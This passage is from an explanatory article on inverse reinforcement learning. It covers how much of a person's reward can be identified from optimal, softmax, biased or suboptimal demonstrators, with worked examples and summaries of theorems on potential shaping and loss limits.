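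The economist Gérard Debreu proved a similar theorem in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, also from 1958. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, sets out the theorem's two conditions, the quadruple condition and solvability. Solvability requires that if a person picks *a* over *b* with a probability of at least π, and *a* over *c* with a probability of at most π, then there is some option *d* such that the person picks *a* over *d* with a probability of exactly π. Three drinks don't satisfy this, but drinks of every strength could, and so could lotteries with every possible probability of winning.

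Ryan also gives an example in which the quadruple condition fails. In it, the probability of picking the better option rises with the gap until it reaches 75 percent, then stays there. Gaps beyond that point all lead to the same behavior, as all gaps do with an optimal demonstrator.

Davidson and Marschak excluded optimal choices for the same reason, by requiring every probability to be strictly between 0 and 1. People always take six cents over five, and thousands of dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition would make the two gaps in value equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They quote an old adage from the study of perception that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never".

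According to Ryan, a major limitation of models in which choice probabilities depend only on utility differences is that people rarely pick a transparently worse option, however small the loss. In the coin example, these models predict that people will choose five cents over six nearly half the time because the gap is so small, even though anyone can see that six is better.

### Do the gaps apply to gambles?

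The friend's trip to the café is a gamble, so using the gaps to plan it requires a further assumption. In case A, the person chooses tea, coffee and water in the ratio 20.1 to 7.4 to 1. If choices follow the softmax rule, the values are 3, 2 and 0. But a person who picked each drink in proportion to its value would choose in the same ratio if the values were 20.1, 7.4 and 1. An even chance of tea or water would then be worth about 10.5, more than coffee, so the friend should go to the café instead of the kiosk. In Baccelli and Mongin's terms, the softmax values are only relatively cardinal, meaning they are unique only once we have chosen the form of the rule that connects values to choices.

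Davidson and Marschak treat the extension to gambles as a separate hypothesis that further choices can test. If an even chance of tea or water is worth halfway between the two, a person should pick tea over the gamble as often as they pick the gamble over water. For the softmax demonstrator, both happen 82 percent of the time. The person who chooses in direct proportion to value would pick tea over the gamble 66 percent of the time, and the gamble over water 91 percent of the time. IRL researchers usually skip this test because they define an action's value as an average over its possible outcomes and assume that the demonstrator's choices follow that average.

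Experiments with even-chance gambles turned out to be difficult. Baccelli and Mongin describe one from 1957 by Davidson, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. The experimenters first had to find an event that people regarded as exactly 50:50 and had no feelings about. Coins and ordinary dice didn't work because subjects seemed to prefer some outcomes, such as heads, to others, so the experimenters used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They then measured utility differences for small amounts of money, but the data did not settle whether people value a gamble at the average of its outcomes.

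## What stays hidden in tasks with many steps?

In the kitchen example, the value gap between tea and coffee is the difference between their rewards. In most tasks, a value gap also depends on what each action leads to later, so an observer who has worked out every gap from the log-odds may still not know what the person likes.

Suppose someone spends each hour at home, in a park, or walking between them. An hour at home is worth 1 to them and an hour in the park is worth 4. The walk to the park is uphill and worth 0, and the walk back is downhill and worth 2. The discount rate is 0.5, so each hour counts half as much as the one before it.

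The best plan is to go to the park and stay there. Staying in the park earns 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which adds up to 8. Walking there from home therefore has an action value of 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Staying home one more hour before setting out has an action value of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Walking's action value is higher by 1, so a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 sets out 73 percent of the time.

This gap has two parts. The walk is worth 1 less than an hour at home, but it leaves the person in the park, where the future is worth 8, instead of at home, where it is worth 4. Discounting turns that difference of 4 into 2, so the gap is −1 + 2 = 1. The observer sees only this total, which could also be 3 − 2 for a person who enjoys the walk but would rather not end up in the park.

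### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a way of turning one reward into another with the same value gaps. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each situation s, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. With a potential of 0 at home and 8 in the park, the example becomes:

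| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home: stay | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| At home: walk to the park | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In the park: stay | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| In the park: walk home | 2 | −6 | 4 | −4 |

The original reward describes a park lover, who puts up with the climb to reach the park. The shaped reward describes a keen walker, who loves the climb, gets nothing from the park itself and dreads the way down. For both of them, the gap in value between the two options is 1 at home and 4 in the park. With β = 1, both therefore set out from home 73 percent of the time and stay in the park 98 percent of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart however many of their choices he sees.

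Shaping gives the walker 4 more than the park lover for the climb, then 4 less for every hour in the park. After discounting, those later losses are 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which add up to 4 and cancel the gain. In general, the γΦ(s′) added on one step cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted on the next, after discounting, so only the potential of the starting situation remains. As Skalse and colleagues prove, every action value in situation s falls by Φ(s). Because this shift is the same for all actions available in s, their softmax frequencies don't change. The same thing happened when every drink became worth 100 more, except that here each situation can have its own constant.

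### What each demonstrator leaves open

Two theorems by Skalse and colleagues describe exactly what unlimited data would leave undetermined, assuming that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount rate and, for a softmax demonstrator, β:

| Demonstrator | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal (Theorem 3.2) | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Softmax (Theorem 3.3) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

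(Some softmax demonstrators choose as if they will make no more mistakes and others allow for their own later ones, but Theorem 3.3 gives both the same ambiguity.)

An optimality-preserving transformation is any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation. As in the recipe for the feasible reward set, it can freely change the value V of each situation and the gap G, which is how much worse each suboptimal action is than the best one. A softmax demonstrator's mistakes determine G but not V.

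An optimal demonstrator's choices can hide a change in reward that a softmax demonstrator's choices reveal. Suppose an hour at home is worth −2 to the park lover instead of 1, and nothing else changes. The action value of staying at home drops from 3 to 0, so the gap at home grows from 1 to 4. An optimal demonstrator still walks to the park and stays there. A softmax demonstrator now stays at home 1.8 percent of the time, down from 27 percent. No choice of potential could produce this new reward, because shaping never changes a gap.

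The difference matters when the best plan isn't available and someone has to choose between worse ones. Suppose a person at home can either stay there forever or walk back and forth forever. If an hour at home is worth 1, staying is worth 2 in total and walking back and forth is worth 1.33. If an hour at home is worth −2, staying is worth −4 and walking back and forth is still worth 1.33. An observer of the optimal demonstrator can't tell which plan is better. Skalse and Abate show that softmax behavior determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the observer saw it. Optimal behavior is guaranteed to do this only if there is a single situation with two actions.

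S′-redistribution is any change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the average the same (S′ stands for the situation that follows). It can also assign any reward to outcomes that never happen. A trip to the café, with its even chance of tea or water, is worth 1.5 on average to a person who values tea at 3 and water at 0. It is also worth 1.5 to a person who values tea at 1 and water at 2, so an observer who sees only how often someone goes to the café can't tell which drink they prefer. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current situation and the action, but potential shaping generally remains.

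Both theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. In practice, an observer learns the policy only in situations the demonstrator reaches. A softmax demonstrator takes every action sometimes, so with unlimited data they visit every situation that anyone could reach from the same starting point. An optimal demonstrator who starts at home goes to the park and never leaves it, so the observer never sees what they would do in a museum on the far side of town. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the softmax result to continuous situations and actions, where the reward is again determined except for shaping and changes to the reward for whatever the demonstrator never does.

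### One free number per situation

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by a different route and explains it with a count. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The observer learns k probabilities in each situation, but these must add up to 1, so only k − 1 are independent. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n numbers undetermined, or one for each situation. The park example has four unknown rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves two numbers undetermined.

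Cao and colleagues study the softmax demonstrator who allows for later mistakes, and a reward that depends only on the situation and the action. They prove that the rewards compatible with a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any number for each situation. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v(s) is then the total value of being in situation s. The policy itself places no restriction on v.

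The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result in 2002 for McFadden and Rust's economic model. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an observer can't tell that model from this one in tasks with many steps either.

Suppose a demonstrator of this kind has β = 1 and the same frequencies as before, 73 percent at home and 98 percent in the park. Here are three of the compatible rewards:

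| v(home), v(park) | Stay at home | Walk to the park | Stay in the park | Walk home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 3.98 | 1.98 |
| 4, 0 | 0.69 | 3.69 | −0.02 | −6.02 |
| 0, 0 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −4.02 |

The numbers in the top row are close to the park lover's, and those in the middle row are close to the walker's. They differ slightly from the earlier numbers because this demonstrator allows for later mistakes. The bottom row shows the logarithm of each probability.

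### Is the log-probability the reward?

The bottom row shows that log π is itself a reward that would produce the observed behavior. If v is 0 everywhere, the future is worth the same wherever the person ends up, so the action values are just the rewards. Applying the softmax rule to log π then gives back π. This already follows from the 2021 formula, but two papers first released in December 2025 start their analysis from it. One of them, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), calls log π a pseudo-reward and shows that it differs from the true reward by potential shaping, with the true total value of each situation as the potential.

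The pseudo-reward is often enough in the environment where the observer collected the data. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that any two policies differ in total reward by the same amount under log π as under the true reward. In the table above, staying at home forever beats walking back and forth by 0.47 under all three rewards. The pseudo-reward can also predict what the same person would do if some of their options disappeared, as long as the remaining options still lead to the same places.

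Kang, however, describes log π as an advantage, meaning the value of an action minus the total value of the situation, and argues that it becomes a reward only after a separate argument divides it into immediate payoff and future value. So log π doesn't describe what the person likes, and the four negative numbers in the bottom row don't mean that the person dislikes everything. The observer chooses v = 0 by convention rather than discovering it. The other December paper, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also follows a convention when it uses a least-squares criterion to pick a standard representative from the same family.

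### When the environment changes

The choice of convention starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose the park closes, so anyone who sets out for it has to turn back at the gate and ends the hour at home. The park lover now prefers to stay in, because an hour at home is worth 1 and the walk is worth 0. The walker still gets 4 for the climb and sets out every hour. An observer who uses log π would predict that either person keeps setting out, because −0.31 is better than −1.31, and would be wrong about the park lover.

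This happens because the old behavior places no limit on what a walk that ends back at home is worth. While the park was open, nobody who set out for it ended up at home, so an observer who attaches the bonus to setting out, instead of to arriving, is making a guess that no one can check against the data. Potential shaping isn't quite to blame, since it is harmless as long as only the dynamics change. It ties the walker's bonus to arriving in the park, so if the shaped reward keeps track of where each step ends, a walk that ends back at home gets no bonus, and both rewards recommend staying in.

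Changing the discount rate does distinguish the park lover from the walker, because the cancellation in shaping depends on γ. If the person now cares only about the current hour, a park lover stays at home and a walker climbs the hill, wherever the observer attaches the bonus.

Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds after even a tiny change in the dynamics, if rewards can depend on outcomes, or in the discount rate, if actions affect what happens next. In the café, suppose tea is worth 1,001.5 and water is worth −998.5. A trip is worth 1.5 on average when each is equally likely. If the chance of tea rises from 50 to 51 percent, the trip becomes worth 21.5. The theorem is about the worst case, and it relies on extreme rewards like these. If the observer knew that every drink was worth between 0 and 3, the same change would leave the average between 1.47 and 1.53. Skalse and Abate agree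 that restricting the possible rewards can help, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

### Fixing the free numbers

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. In Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that its cost is part of the model rather than an estimate. Magnac and Thesmar proved that such an assumption determines all the other rewards, so if it is wrong, they will be wrong too. In the park example, an observer who assumed that both walks were worth 0 would conclude that an hour at home was worth 0.33 and an hour in the park 2.67, instead of 1 and 4. These rewards produce exactly the same value gaps, so the observer couldn't detect the error from the behavior.

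Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the situation, not the action, so that the immediate rewards cancel and the gaps reflect only future rewards. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. In the park example, the gaps at home and in the park would have to be equal, but the observed gaps are 1 and 4.

Collecting a different kind of data requires less guessing. Cao and colleagues prove that two softmax demonstrators with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a single constant, if their discount rates or dynamics differ in a suitable way. Suppose the park lover has a friend with the same tastes who never thinks beyond the current hour. The friend's value gaps are just differences in immediate reward, so the friend's mistakes show that an hour at home is worth 1 more than the walk to the park. The observer already knows that the park lover's gap at home is 1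 in favor of walking, so the future must contribute 2. Being in the park is therefore worth 4 more than being at home, which rules out the walker, for whom it is worth 4 less.

In practice, this works only if the two demonstrators are different enough. At a discount rate of γ, the park lover's gap at home is −1 + 4γ as long as going to the park is the best plan. If the observer compares rates of 0.5 and 0.49, the gaps are 1 and 0.96, and the person sets out 73.1 and 72.3 percent of the time. Dividing the 0.04 difference in gaps by the 0.01 difference in rates gives the correct answer of 4. But an error of only 0.2 percentage points in one of the frequencies would change the answer by about 1. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations have to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward.

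Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities and discount rates. They also find that the test fails for any number of demonstrators in a common case, where part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A person may enjoy every sunny hour far more than every rainy one, but if this adds the same amount to all their options, it never affects a choice. The observer could still learn how sunshine changes the person's preference between the park and home, but not how much the person likes sunshine in itself, which the observer would need to know to advise them on whether to move to a sunnier town.

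## Which kinds of mistake carry information about value?

A softmax demonstrator's mistakes reveal the gap in value between two actions because they become rarer as the gap grows, and the observer knows how much rarer. Let f(g) be the probability that the demonstrator takes the worse action when the gap is g. The observer estimates f(g) from how often the demonstrator makes mistakes, then works backward to g. This works only if different gaps give different values of f and the observer knows what f is.

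Suppose the person in the kitchen uses a drinks machine. On 90 percent of mornings they press the button for their favorite drink. On the other 10 percent they are half asleep and press one of the three buttons at random. Over 1,000 mornings, the average counts are roughly:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 933 | 33 | 33 |
| Case B | 933 | 33 | 33 |

A cup of coffee is equally likely in both cases, so an observer who starts at 50:50 stays there, just as with the optimal demonstrator. The observer can't even tell from the counts that the person prefers coffee to water, only that tea is the favorite and that the person is half asleep about one morning in ten. Some learning algorithms explore by acting at random for a fixed share of the time, and their exploratory actions reveal just as little about value gaps.

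Other rules reveal a bit more. A person who takes their second choice on 8 percent of mornings and their last choice on 2 percent reveals the full ranking, but the percentages are the same in case A and case B. A person who can't tell two drinks apart when their values differ by less than 1.5 picks tea and coffee equally often in case A, where the gap is 1, and never picks coffee in case B, where it is 2. The observer can tell these cases apart within a few mornings, but can't tell a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 1.

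Random slips can also carry information indirectly, if the person plans around them. A hiker who knows that one step in ten goes astray will keep further from a cliff edge the more they would mind falling. The slips are equally frequent however bad the fall would be, but an observer can infer something about how much the hiker would mind falling from the length of the detour.

### Do people's mistakes depend on the gap?

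When people judge which of two sounds is louder or which of two lines is longer, they make more mistakes the closer the two are. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, found the same pattern in economic decisions that have an objectively correct answer. Error rates rose gradually as the options became closer in expected value. If the mistakes had been unrelated to the options' values, the error rate would have stayed the same.

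But people also follow rules of thumb, which can produce mistakes for reasons unrelated to the gap in value between the options. *Noise and Bias* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani, 2025) describes decisions as a mixture of two processes. One is imprecise value maximization, which produces mistakes that depend on the gap. The other is a shortcut, such as taking whichever option is certain.

Such a shortcut changes how often the person makes the wrong choice between the kiosk and the café. Suppose they fetch their own drink and are a softmax demonstrator with β = 1, except that on a fifth of all days they just take the sure option, coffee from the kiosk. The kiosk is better by 0.5 in case A, and the café is better by 0.5 in case B. Without the shortcut, the person would go to the wrong place 38 percent of the time in both cases. The shortcut lowers that rate to 30 percent in case A and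 raises it to 50 percent in case B. An observer who knows about the shortcut can correct for it, but one who doesn't would conclude in case B that the person values the two trips equally.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested for this pattern in two experiments. In one, participants had to revise a belief after seeing new evidence, and the shortcut was to stick with whatever had been more likely beforehand. In the other, they chose between lotteries, and the shortcut was to take a sure amount if there was one. For the lotteries, the researchers estimated each participant's values from a separate set of choices, so the gaps and the error rates came from different data. In both experiments, mistakes became more frequent as gaps became smaller, and at any given gap they were more frequent when the shortcut led to the wrong option. Human mistakes therefore seem to carry information about gaps, but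 to extract it an observer must first separate the choices where a shortcut helped from those where it hurt.

### Mistakes that depend on the reward

Some biases involve no randomness. A person who never thinks more than an hour ahead may do the same thing every time they are in the same situation, so an observer can't learn anything from how often they make each choice. Their behavior can still reveal the reward if different rewards lead to different mistakes.

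As an absurd example, suppose a person always drinks coffee in case A and always drinks water in case B. They never get the tea they like best, but an observer who knows about this habit can tell the cases apart after one morning. Chan and colleagues prove that a demonstrator like this exists for tasks of any size. They number the possible rewards and the possible policies, and a demonstrator with reward number 5 follows policy number 5. This is a code, not a psychological bias, and they call it artificial and contrived. But it shows the limit on what an observer can learn, since a demonstrator who never varies can reveal at most one choice per situation. With two actions in each of ten situations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, so the observer can learn at most ten bits.

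Chan and colleagues then ask whether biases that psychologists have actually described can beat optimal behavior. They start from the Bellman equation, which the values of an optimal demonstrator satisfy:

V(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In other words, the value of a situation is the highest action value available in it. Each bias changes one part of the equation:

| Bias | Change to the equation |
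|---|---|
| Boltzmann | An average of the action values, weighted by exp(β × action value), replaces the maximum, and the person chooses by softmax |
| Illusion of control | The person replaces each outcome's probability P with Pⁿ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | The person multiplies each P by exp(ω × [R + γV(s′)]) and rescales |
| Prospect bias | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), and a loss of x counts as −c × log(1 + x) |
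| Extremal | The larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV(s′) replaces R + γV(s′), so peaks count instead of totals |
| Myopic discount | γ is lower than the true discount rate |
| Myopic value iteration | The person looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | [R + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)] replaces R + γV(s′) |

The letters n, ω, c, α, h and k set the strength of each bias. For example, the café has tea worth 3 on half of all days and water worth 0 on the rest. An optimist with ω = 1 multiplies the odds of tea by exp(3), about 20, and so behaves as if the café had tea 95 percent of the time. A pessimist with ω = −1 behaves as if it had tea 5 percent of the time.

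### Eight biases in random tasks

Chan and colleagues tested the biases in 20 randomly generated tasks. Each task had ten situations with two actions per situation, and each action could lead to two situations. The discount rate was 0.99. The demonstrator earned a reward for leaving any of three situations. Each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions.

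In each run, a simulated demonstrator with one of the biases acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. An observer who knew the type and strength of the bias then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of the 64 rewards. The measure of success was log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. It is 0 if the observer is certain of the true reward and 0.69 if they give it a 50 percent chance. An observer who considers all 64 rewards equally likely has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

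With enough data, seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, had some strength at which they led to a lower log loss than optimal behavior did. The advantage was largest with 30 steps, where optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann with β = 10. Longer demonstrations favor the biased demonstrators because an optimal demonstrator who behaves identically under two rewards will keep doing so, and the extra steps won't help tell those rewards apart.

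The name "illusion of control" is misleading for the runner-up. People with that illusion think outcomes are more predictable than they are, which corresponds to n above 1. At n = 0.1, the demonstrator underestimates how predictable outcomes are, treating a 90 percent chance as if it were 55 percent.

Prospect bias may have failed because it changes only the size of the rewards. As Chan and colleagues note, a person with this bias behaves exactly like an optimal demonstrator with a different reward. The logarithm also squeezes rewards together. For example, gains of 1 and 4 count as 0.69 and 1.61, so the larger is only 2.3 times the smaller instead of 4 times.

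These results show that biases can help inference, but not that they usually do. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0, for instance, acts completely at random and reveals nothing. For the statistical comparison with optimal behavior, Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing how all the strengths performed, but a real person's bias may have any strength.

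### What a short-sighted person reveals and hides

The walk to the park shows that a bias can be informative without any randomness. An optimal park lover walks to the park and stays there whether an hour at home is worth 1 or −2. Someone who cares only about the current hour would stay at home in the first case, because the walk is worth 0, and set out in the second. Their first move therefore reveals which of the two values home has, which the optimal park lover's choices can't do.

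But short-sightedness hides other rewards from the observer. Suppose an hour in the park were worth 0 instead of 4. The optimal demonstrator would now stay at home, and the observer would notice the difference. The short-sighted demonstrator stays at home either way, because they don't look far enough ahead to take the park into account. Which demonstrator is more informative depends on which rewards the observer is unsure about.

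Chan and colleagues found broadly similar results in the random tasks and on their 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, where each of the two rewards could be anything from 0 to 4, giving 25 combinations. They inspected individual policies and saw why some biases helped. When the larger reward is 4, an optimal demonstrator takes a detour around a hole to reach it, whether the smaller reward is 1 or 0. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is 1 and ignores it if it is 0. The short-sighted demonstrator often ends up with less, but the observer learns whether the smaller reward is worth anything to them.

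Optimism helps for a different reason. In some cells next to a hole, an optimal demonstrator moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, because the penalty of 10 outweighs either reward. An optimist with ω = 3.16 discounts the danger and heads straight for the larger reward, up in one case and down in the other, so the move reveals which reward the person prefers.

### Short-sighted drivers

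Their last experiment used a more realistic setting, the simulated driver who merges into a lane between two other cars. The driver repeatedly plans a short sequence of moves, carries out the first and plans again. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The observer starts with a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, because the driver's weight on keeping to a target speed is equally likely to be any of four values.

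| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Return from estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.856 |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars, whatever the weight on speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake the car in front by going off the road if the weight on speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. The log losses fit this explanation closely. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the observer is left with two equally likely weights either way, and the log loss is log 2 = 0.693. If only one weight does, the observer identifies that weight a quarter of the time and is otherwise left with three equally likely weights, so the average log loss is ¾ × log 3 = 0.824.

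Nearly all the information therefore comes from seeing whether the driver leaves the road. Each driver reveals at most a rough division of the four weights into two groups. The driver who plans seven steps ahead is the most far-sighted of the three that Chan and colleagues tried, but even that driver isn't optimal.

The last column of the table comes from a second method, which estimates a single reward instead of a probability for each possible reward. It shows how well a car would do by planning with that estimate, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of driving straight ahead at a constant speed. The differences in this column are much smaller. Even the nearly uninformative demonstrations led to a score of 0.856, because a car can merge reasonably well without knowing exactly how much the driver cares about speed. The test was easier than a real application would be,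 because it used only one weight and the method began its search at the true reward.

None of these experiments used human subjects, and Chan and colleagues give two reasons. Experimenters can't choose which bias a person has, since people have a mixture of them, and nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check whether the observer has inferred it correctly. Simulation solves both problems, but it also gives the observer perfect knowledge of the bias. If the observer's model of the bias is wrong, its inference can be worse than no inference at all.

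### Knowing only how much a person loses

An observer may have no idea why someone makes mistakes but still know roughly how much they lose by them. A racing team may not be able to model how its junior drivers think, but it knows about how far they fall short of the professionals. In the earlier example of the housemate who always drinks coffee, the observer could rule out case B just by knowing that the housemate loses at most 1.5 a morning.

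Poiani, Curti and colleagues develop this idea in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the published version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. The observer watches one optimal demonstrator and any number of suboptimal ones, and knows a limit ξ on how much each suboptimal demonstrator loses. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal demonstrator's policy optimal and if

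V(s) − Vᵢ(s) ≤ ξᵢ

for every situation s and every suboptimal demonstrator i. V is the total that the optimal demonstrator can expect from s onward, and Vᵢ is what demonstrator i can expect.

This approach can even extract information from the choices of the half-asleep person at the drinks machine. In both case A and case B, they drink coffee on one morning in thirty and water on another one in thirty, but their losses differ. The losses from coffee and water are 1 and 3 in case A, for an average of 0.13 a morning, and 2 and 3 in case B, for an average of 0.17. An observer who knows that tea is the favorite and that the person loses at most 0.15 a morning on average can rule out case B. All the information about the gap comes from that limit, since the frequencies show only which mistakes the person makes and how often.

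In a task with many steps, a suboptimal demonstrator's total loss is the sum of the value gaps of all the mistakes they make, with later ones discounted. No single mistake can cost more than the total allows. If a demonstrator takes the suboptimal action a with probability πᵢ(a | s) in situation s, and can expect to be in s a discounted total of d times, then

gap ≤ ξᵢ / (d × πᵢ(a | s)).

In the construction of the feasible reward set, the gaps G could be any non-negative numbers, but suboptimal demonstrators put an upper limit on some of them.

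Poiani and colleagues find that a suboptimal demonstrator shrinks the feasible set only under two conditions. First, the demonstrator has to do something that the optimal one doesn't, because the limit on loss applies only to actions that somebody takes. A housemate who also drinks tea every morning adds no information. Second, the limit has to be tight enough. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, nobody can lose more than 10 in total, so a limit of 10 or higher rules nothing out.

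In their simplest example, there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal demonstrator always takes the first. If we plot the two rewards as a point in a square, this choice rules out the half where the second action has the higher reward. A second demonstrator always takes the other action and is known to lose at most 0.5, so the rewards differ by at most 0.5. That rules out a quarter of the remaining half. A limit of 0.1 would have ruled out 81 percent of that half. The best demonstrator to add is therefore one who behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well.

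These are all upper limits, so they can only show that gaps are small. An observer who knows that someone loses at least a certain amount can also rule out small gaps, and Poiani and colleagues show that their theory extends to this case. Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set for a demonstrator whose loss lies in a known range. If the observer knew that the coffee-drinking housemate lost between 0.8 and 1.2 a morning, the gap between tea and coffee would have to be in that range too, which would give the observer almost the same cardinal information as a softmax demonstrator's choice frequencies.

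### Where the limit comes from

The observer has to get the limit from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Poiani and colleagues give formulas for a few situations. One applies when the suboptimal demonstrator has the same reward as the optimal one and plans perfectly, but with a discount rate γ′ instead of γ. The loss is then at most

2 × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)].

If the two rates are 0.9 and 0.89, the formula gives 1.8 out of a possible 10. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it gives 10, so it rules out nothing. Another formula uses only how similar the two demonstrators' policies are. It holds for every reward, so it can't shrink the feasible set.

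Poiani and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a standard forest management problem with ten situations and two actions. They ran an algorithm that improves a policy in stages and treated the unfinished policy from each stage as a suboptimal demonstrator. The ceilings on many of the gaps fell well below the default of 10. But they calculated each demonstrator's limit from the true reward, which a real observer would not know.

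Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set with suboptimal demonstrators always takes at least as many samples as estimating it from the optimal demonstrator alone. It can take many more if the suboptimal demonstrators rarely take some of their actions, because the upper bound on the number of samples depends on how often they take those actions.

### Learning without any optimal demonstrator

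Poiani and colleagues still need one person who always gets it right. Kim and colleagues drop this requirement. They collect the rewards under which each demonstrator loses no more than a declared limit ε, and keep the rewards that are in all of these sets:

(best possible total) − (demonstrator k's total) ≤ εₖ for every k.

Adding a demonstrator can never make this joint set larger. It makes the set strictly smaller exactly when

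ε′ < the largest loss that the new demonstrator would have under any reward still in the set.

At least one remaining reward must make the newcomer look worse than the observer knows them to be. The observer then rules out that reward.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the earlier demonstrators have together covered 50 different combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends a fifth of their time on combinations nobody has tried before. One reward still in the set gives the same amount for each of the 50 familiar combinations and nothing for anything else. Under this reward, all the earlier demonstrators look perfect, but the newcomer loses a fifth of the available reward. If the newcomer's declared limit is lower than that loss, this reward is ruled out. Since Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1, each familiar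 combination gives 1/50, so the limit has to be below 0.2/50 = 0.004.

Demonstrators who are all bad in different ways can still be useful. Suppose a café's regular customer prefers tea to coffee at breakfast and juice to water at lunch, each by 1 point. One new waiter has learned the breakfast order but always brings water at lunch, and another has learned the lunch order but always brings coffee at breakfast. An observer doesn't know what the customer likes, but does know that each waiter falls short of a perfect day by at most 1 point.

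The first waiter's limit means juice can't be better than water by more than 1, and the second waiter's means the same for tea over coffee. These limits aren't enough to find the right order, because a customer who liked all four drinks equally would fit them too. Kim and colleagues therefore also use a baseline policy known to be much worse than the demonstrators. Among the rewards that fit both limits, they choose the one that makes the demonstrators' average as good as possible compared with the baseline. If the baseline is a stranger who brings coffee and then water, this reward puts tea ahead of coffee by 1 and juice ahead of water by 1. The observer now knows that the customer's ideal day is tea and then juice, which neither waiter ever served.

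An observer who pooled the waiters' choices and fitted a softmax would find that tea and coffee were equally common at breakfast, and conclude that the customer didn't care. But the waiters' mistakes come from ignorance, and a waiter who doesn't know the breakfast order brings coffee however much the customer hates it, so the observer can't infer the size of the gaps from how often the mistakes occur. The size comes entirely from the limits the observer assumes on each waiter's losses. If the observer had assumed that each waiter lost up to 2 a day, both gaps would have come out as 2.

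Kim and colleagues prove that the limits alone can sometimes be enough. Suppose a demonstrator's declared limit is 1, and they fall 0.95 short of the best behavior under the true reward. Now consider a wrong reward under which the truly best behavior is 0.2 short of the maximum. If the demonstrator is still at least 0.95 behind that behavior under the wrong reward, they are at least 1.15 short of the maximum, which exceeds their limit and rules out the wrong reward. If at least one demonstrator rules out each seriously wrong reward in this way, the truly best behavior is close to optimal under every reward that remains. None of the demonstrators has to be good, but together they have to cover enough different behavior, and their limits have to be close to their real losses.

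### Tests with portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid where the demonstrators had to reach a corner. The grid had 20 portals that led from one cell to another, and the demonstrators differed in which ones they knew about. Apart from ignoring the portals they didn't know about, they took the best route. The comparison method was a softmax fit with β = 1 for everyone. The results show how far the truly optimal behavior falls short under the reward that each method inferred, so lower is better and 0 is perfect:

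| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each new demonstrator knows one more portal: limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new demonstrator knows one more portal: softmax | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each demonstrator knows one different portal: limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each demonstrator knows one different portal: softmax | 0.564 | 0.550 |

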